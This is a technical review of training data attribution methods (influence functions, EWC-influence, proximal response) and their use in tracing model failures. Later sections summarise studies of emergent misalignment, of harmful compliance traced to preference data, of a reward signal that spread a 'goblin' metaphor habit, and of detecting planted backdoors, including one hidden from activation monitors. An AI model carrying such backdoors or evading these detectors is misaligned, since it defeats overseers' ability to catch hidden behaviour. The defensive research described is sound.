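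The average p-value of 0.692 is too high, since a well-calibrated test would average 0.5 even if no image had any effect. This is likely because the networks trained with and without an image shared their starting weights, but the test ignored this pairing and compared every network with every other. The p-values are therefore more useful for identifying noisy settings than for estimating how many effects are real.

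In the MNIST experiment with varying starting weights, no estimation method's average scores correlated with the average effect of retraining, but most methods predicted which pairs had stable effects. Such pairs were rare but appeared in most of the experiments, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attributions only for them.

The effect of deleting a group of images is easier to measure than the effect of deleting one. Suppose that deleting one image changes the average loss on a failure by a tenth of the standard deviation between training runs. Estimating that change with a standard error of half its size takes 800 runs with the image and 800 without it. If deleting 450 images changes the loss by a full standard deviation, eight runs of each kind give the same relative precision. The ranking of individual images can therefore vary from run to run even when the repair from deleting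 the whole group is reproducible.

### Errors in the approximate posterior

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the results of retraining. They mostly retrained from the existing weights, which removes random initialization as a source of disagreement between the two.

The cleanest test in "Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile" used Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, for which the matrix of second derivatives could be computed exactly. The Spearman correlation between the estimated influences and the effects measured by retraining was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero and acts like a Gaussian prior, but 0.51 without it. In a separate comparison, widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding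 layers also lowered it. Replacing the exact inverse with Koh and Liang's random recursion made little difference, so most of the error came from the local approximation to the loss. EWC relies on a similar approximation.

For larger networks, Basu and colleagues took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on a test image and checked their order by retraining. These are the Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay:

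| Network | MNIST, highest-loss test image | MNIST, median-loss test image | CIFAR-10, highest-loss test image | CIFAR-10, median-loss test image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The estimates were usually better for the test image with the highest loss, which is encouraging for tracing failures. But each figure comes from a single test image, and for the small network the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. The order of the top 40 training examples also matters less to an engineer than whether those 40 belong at the top. Weight decay did not always help, and VGG13 and ResNet-18 did better without it on CIFAR-10.

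On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 for both test images. They then trained the model for two more epochs without removing any images. The loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. Changes of that size can easily hide the effect of deleting one image. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the earlier experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* and say that the proposed reason for the fragility remains unclear.

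### Deleting an example and retraining without it

The averaging model shows how extra training can distort such a test. Suppose training on {0, 0, 0, 4} stops early, at an estimate of 1.5 instead of 1. The engineer deletes one of the 0s and continues training to convergence, which brings the estimate to 1.33. The deletion raised the estimate by 0.33, because further training on all four readings would have brought it to 1. Comparing the estimates before and after the deletion would wrongly suggest that it lowered the estimate by 0.17.

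*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) calls this the non-convergence gap, one of five reasons it gives for the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining. Two others are that retraining begins from random weights instead of the trained ones, and that damping holds the estimate close to the trained weights. The remaining two are numerical and come from extrapolating in a straight line and solving a large system of equations only approximately.

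To compare the five, they retrained networks 20 times, each time without a different random example. The numerical errors were at least ten times smaller than the other gaps for most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the result of retraining. They call it the proximal Bregman response function. For a classifier and one deleted example z, it gives the weights that minimise

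(1/N) Σ over training inputs of KL(old prediction ‖ new prediction) + (1/N) log p(z|θ) + (g/2) ‖θ − θ̂‖²

The middle term makes the network fit z worse. The other two terms keep its predictions and weights close to those of the trained network, and g sets the amount of damping. In the early-stopping example without damping, this moves the estimate in the right direction but too far, from 1.5 to 2.

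For small changes in the weights, the first term is approximately ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀJ(θ − θ̂). Substituting this approximation and setting g = 0 turns the formula into the EWC-deletion objective with its sign reversed and divided by N, so EWC-deletion is a simplified version of the proximal response. The update behind EWC-influence has the same form, but with the failures in place of z and the opposite sign on the likelihood. Bae and colleagues' argument therefore also applies to both methods.

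The table gives Spearman correlations between influence estimates and the change in test loss on MNIST, measured in three ways.

| Network | Retraining from the original starting weights | Continued training from the trained weights | Proximal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
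| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Retraining used the same starting weights as the original network, so a new random start can't explain the near-zero correlations in the first column. With only 20 deletions, though, a correlation between about −0.4 and 0.4 is hard to distinguish from zero. Random images also have tiny effects, which makes this a hard test for a method meant to find the most harmful images.

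Basu and colleagues reported that retraining from scratch and retraining from the trained weights gave similar results. Bae and colleagues note that earlier studies used strong weight decay or trained to convergence, which reduces the gaps. They also found that the gap between the two kinds of retraining and the straight-line error both grow as more examples are removed. This matters for Tanno and colleagues' experiments because they deleted between 15% and 40% of the training data.

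### This model or the next one

An attribution score can describe either a particular trained model or the training procedure. The proximal response measures which images a deployed classifier's current weights depend on, which is what an engineer needs to know to patch it. To clean the dataset before training a replacement, the engineer needs to know what new training runs would produce. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the proximal response as its target for language models.

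This defence of influence functions is fair, but it holds them to a lower standard. A correlation of 0.99 with the proximal response shows that the calculation is accurate, but not that a network trained without the named images would stop misreading 7s.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) try to predict how the whole distribution of trained networks changes when an example is removed. They attribute the poor agreement between influence estimates and retraining in single-deletion tests to noise, because one deletion changes the distribution so little that detecting the change takes many runs. They prove that, under certain assumptions and after long enough training, shifting each trained network by its influence estimate gives approximate samples of networks trained without the example.

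Late in training on a concrete-strength regression, influence estimates reached a correlation of about 90% with unrolled differentiation, which tracks an example's effect through every training step. The same study reports that common methods approximate the distribution after a single deletion well. Nguyen and colleagues had found no correlation in the averages, but they averaged only ten separate runs, so noise could have hidden some agreement.

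Removing an example can also change how much networks' predictions vary without changing their average much. In a one-dimensional regression, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that one example had the largest effect on the mean prediction and a different one had the largest effect on the distribution. Removing the second example changed the mean only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain.

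Suppose that, on one failure, every network trained with a certain image gives the correct label a probability of 0.3. Of the networks trained without it, half give the label 0.1 and half give it 0.9. The average log-probability is the same in both cases, so the average effect on the loss is zero. But the average probability rises from 0.3 to 0.5, so r(C), which uses the average probability, is log(0.5/0.3), or 0.51. EWC-influence would not detect this effect because it follows only one setting of the weights.

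### Failures of language models

Tanno and colleagues tested only image classifiers. Scoring a language model's whole training set with EWC-influence would take a lot of computation, because the method needs two predictions for every training example, one before the update and one after. A prediction takes roughly a third of the computation of a training step, so for a model that sees each passage once, scoring the whole set would take about two-thirds of the computation of the original training. A second failure set would add another third, since the engineer could reuse the predictions made before the update.

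Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, and recent studies have traced several failures to them. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied OLMo 2, a language model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The model complied with dangerous requests if the prompt also contained harmless formatting instructions. To find the cause, they computed differences in the model's internal activations for the test prompts and for each preference pair, then ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched those for the test prompts.

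Xiao and Aranguri checked the ranking by retraining. Removing the top-ranked pairs reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, and swapping their preferred and rejected answers reduced it by 78%. This is stronger evidence about real failures than an experiment with planted errors, because the problem arose in the model's actual training data. The larger reduction from swapping supports the earlier point that correcting a label can achieve more than deleting the example. They report that, once trained, their method cost less than a tenth as much as gradient-based attribution or having a language model judge the data.

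Two other studies examine emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. *Concept Influence* (2026) used four such datasets, including insecure code and bad medical advice, mixed with ordinary data. It ranked the examples by their influence on traits such as sycophancy, then retrained models to check the ranking. Some bad examples produced much stronger traits than others, so simply dividing the data into good and bad would have missed part of the cause.

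*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering data by attribution scores could substantially strengthen or weaken emergent misalignment. Scores from one model family were useful for filtering another's data, but worked best on the model that produced them, so the responsible examples seem to depend partly on the model. Scoring how harmful each example looked also identified important examples, without access to the model's weights. As with confident learning, a general detector may be enough when the bad examples are recognizable as such.

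None of these studies uses Tanno and colleagues' method of a continual-learning update on the failures. Xiao and Aranguri compare activations, and the other two use influence scores. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) uses a model's internal representations and their gradients. The method most similar to EWC-influence is in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026). It adjusts one copy of the model to make an output more likely and another to make that output less likely, then compares their losses on the training data. The paper reports strong agreement with models retrained from scratch, but presents the method as backward influence estimation, without a Bayesian derivation.

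*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) uses a posterior, approximated with a Gaussian process, and scores a set of examples by how much more uncertain the model's prediction becomes when that set is removed. In the averaging model, deleting any one of the readings {0, 0, 0, 4} raises the variance of a new reading from 1.25 to 1.33, so the 4 and the 0s all get the same score, 0.03. The score can identify examples that inform a prediction, but in this model it can't distinguish those that made the prediction wrong.

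*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tests whether superficial resemblance misleads attribution methods. It fine-tunes a language model on invented facts, adds documents that share words with the questions but don't contain the answers, and checks whether the methods still rank the right documents first.

### Several stages of training

Language models usually go through several stages of training. An example from an early stage affects the final model only through the later stages, so a proper retraining test has to repeat those stages too. Updating a posterior one dataset at a time doesn't cover a stage that trains the model to earn a reward, because a reward is not the likelihood of a dataset.

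A recent failure came from such a stage. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the cause was a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality that accidentally favoured creature metaphors. This personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times the rate in other responses. A feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI turned off the personality and removed the reward. Deleting individual training answers would have left the reward in place, and it would have reinforced new answers of the same kind.

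Feedback loops also break the assumption that examples are independent given the parameters. Suppose the averaging model learns from {0, 0, 0, 4}, reaches an estimate of 1, produces four outputs of 1 and trains on those as well. The estimate stays at 1. Deleting the 4 now lowers it only to 4/7, or 0.57, because the outputs the 4 influenced are still in the data. If the 4 had never been there, the model would have produced four 0s and its final estimate would be 0.

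### When the training data is unavailable

Every method that ranks training examples needs access to them. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) distinguishes developers, who have the model and its training details, from outsiders, such as data providers who want to know the value of their contribution. An outsider's options depend largely on what the developer discloses.

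Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use posterior samples for a different task: detecting when a model produces an output by an unusual internal process, such as a backdoor. This task needs no training data, so they start from the finished model and a small trusted set of inputs that it handles normally. They draw many slightly different versions of the model using the local sampling method of Kreer and colleagues, and record each version's loss on the trusted inputs and on a new one. They measure the loss on the new input against the model's own answer, so they don't need the correct label.

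If the new input relies on the same internal processes as some of the trusted ones, their losses should rise and fall together. A low correlation suggests an anomaly. Keenan and colleagues argue that a well-hidden backdoor must depend mostly on weight changes that hardly affect normal inputs, since ordinary testing would otherwise reveal it. Moving the weights in those directions changes the loss on triggered inputs but not on trusted ones.

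They tested image classifiers with planted backdoors, using a score that rises as the attack's success rate falls and drops as normal accuracy falls. Doing nothing scores 0.5. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, their best version for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. They chose the detection threshold that gave the highest score, which makes the result somewhat optimistic, though they did the same for the existing defence. With only 0.1% poisoned, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59.

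The results on language models were stronger. One backdoor in Gemma 2 2B activated when a user's biography implied they were a software engineer. The method ranked a triggered prompt as more anomalous than a normal one 98% of the time, compared with 76% for the best of four detectors based on internal activations. It also separated the two perfectly in a model deliberately trained to disguise those activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reached about 99% with a simpler trigger.

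The method takes more compute than the activation-based detectors, and someone has to find inputs on which both the model's answer and its reasoning are trustworthy. It also can't identify the training examples behind a failure. An ordinary 7 misread as a 1 probably wouldn't stand out, because the classifier likely relies on the same features it uses for genuine 1s. But the loss records might help an engineer sort failures by cause. In a language model with two backdoors, the prompts that triggered each one formed a separate cluster.
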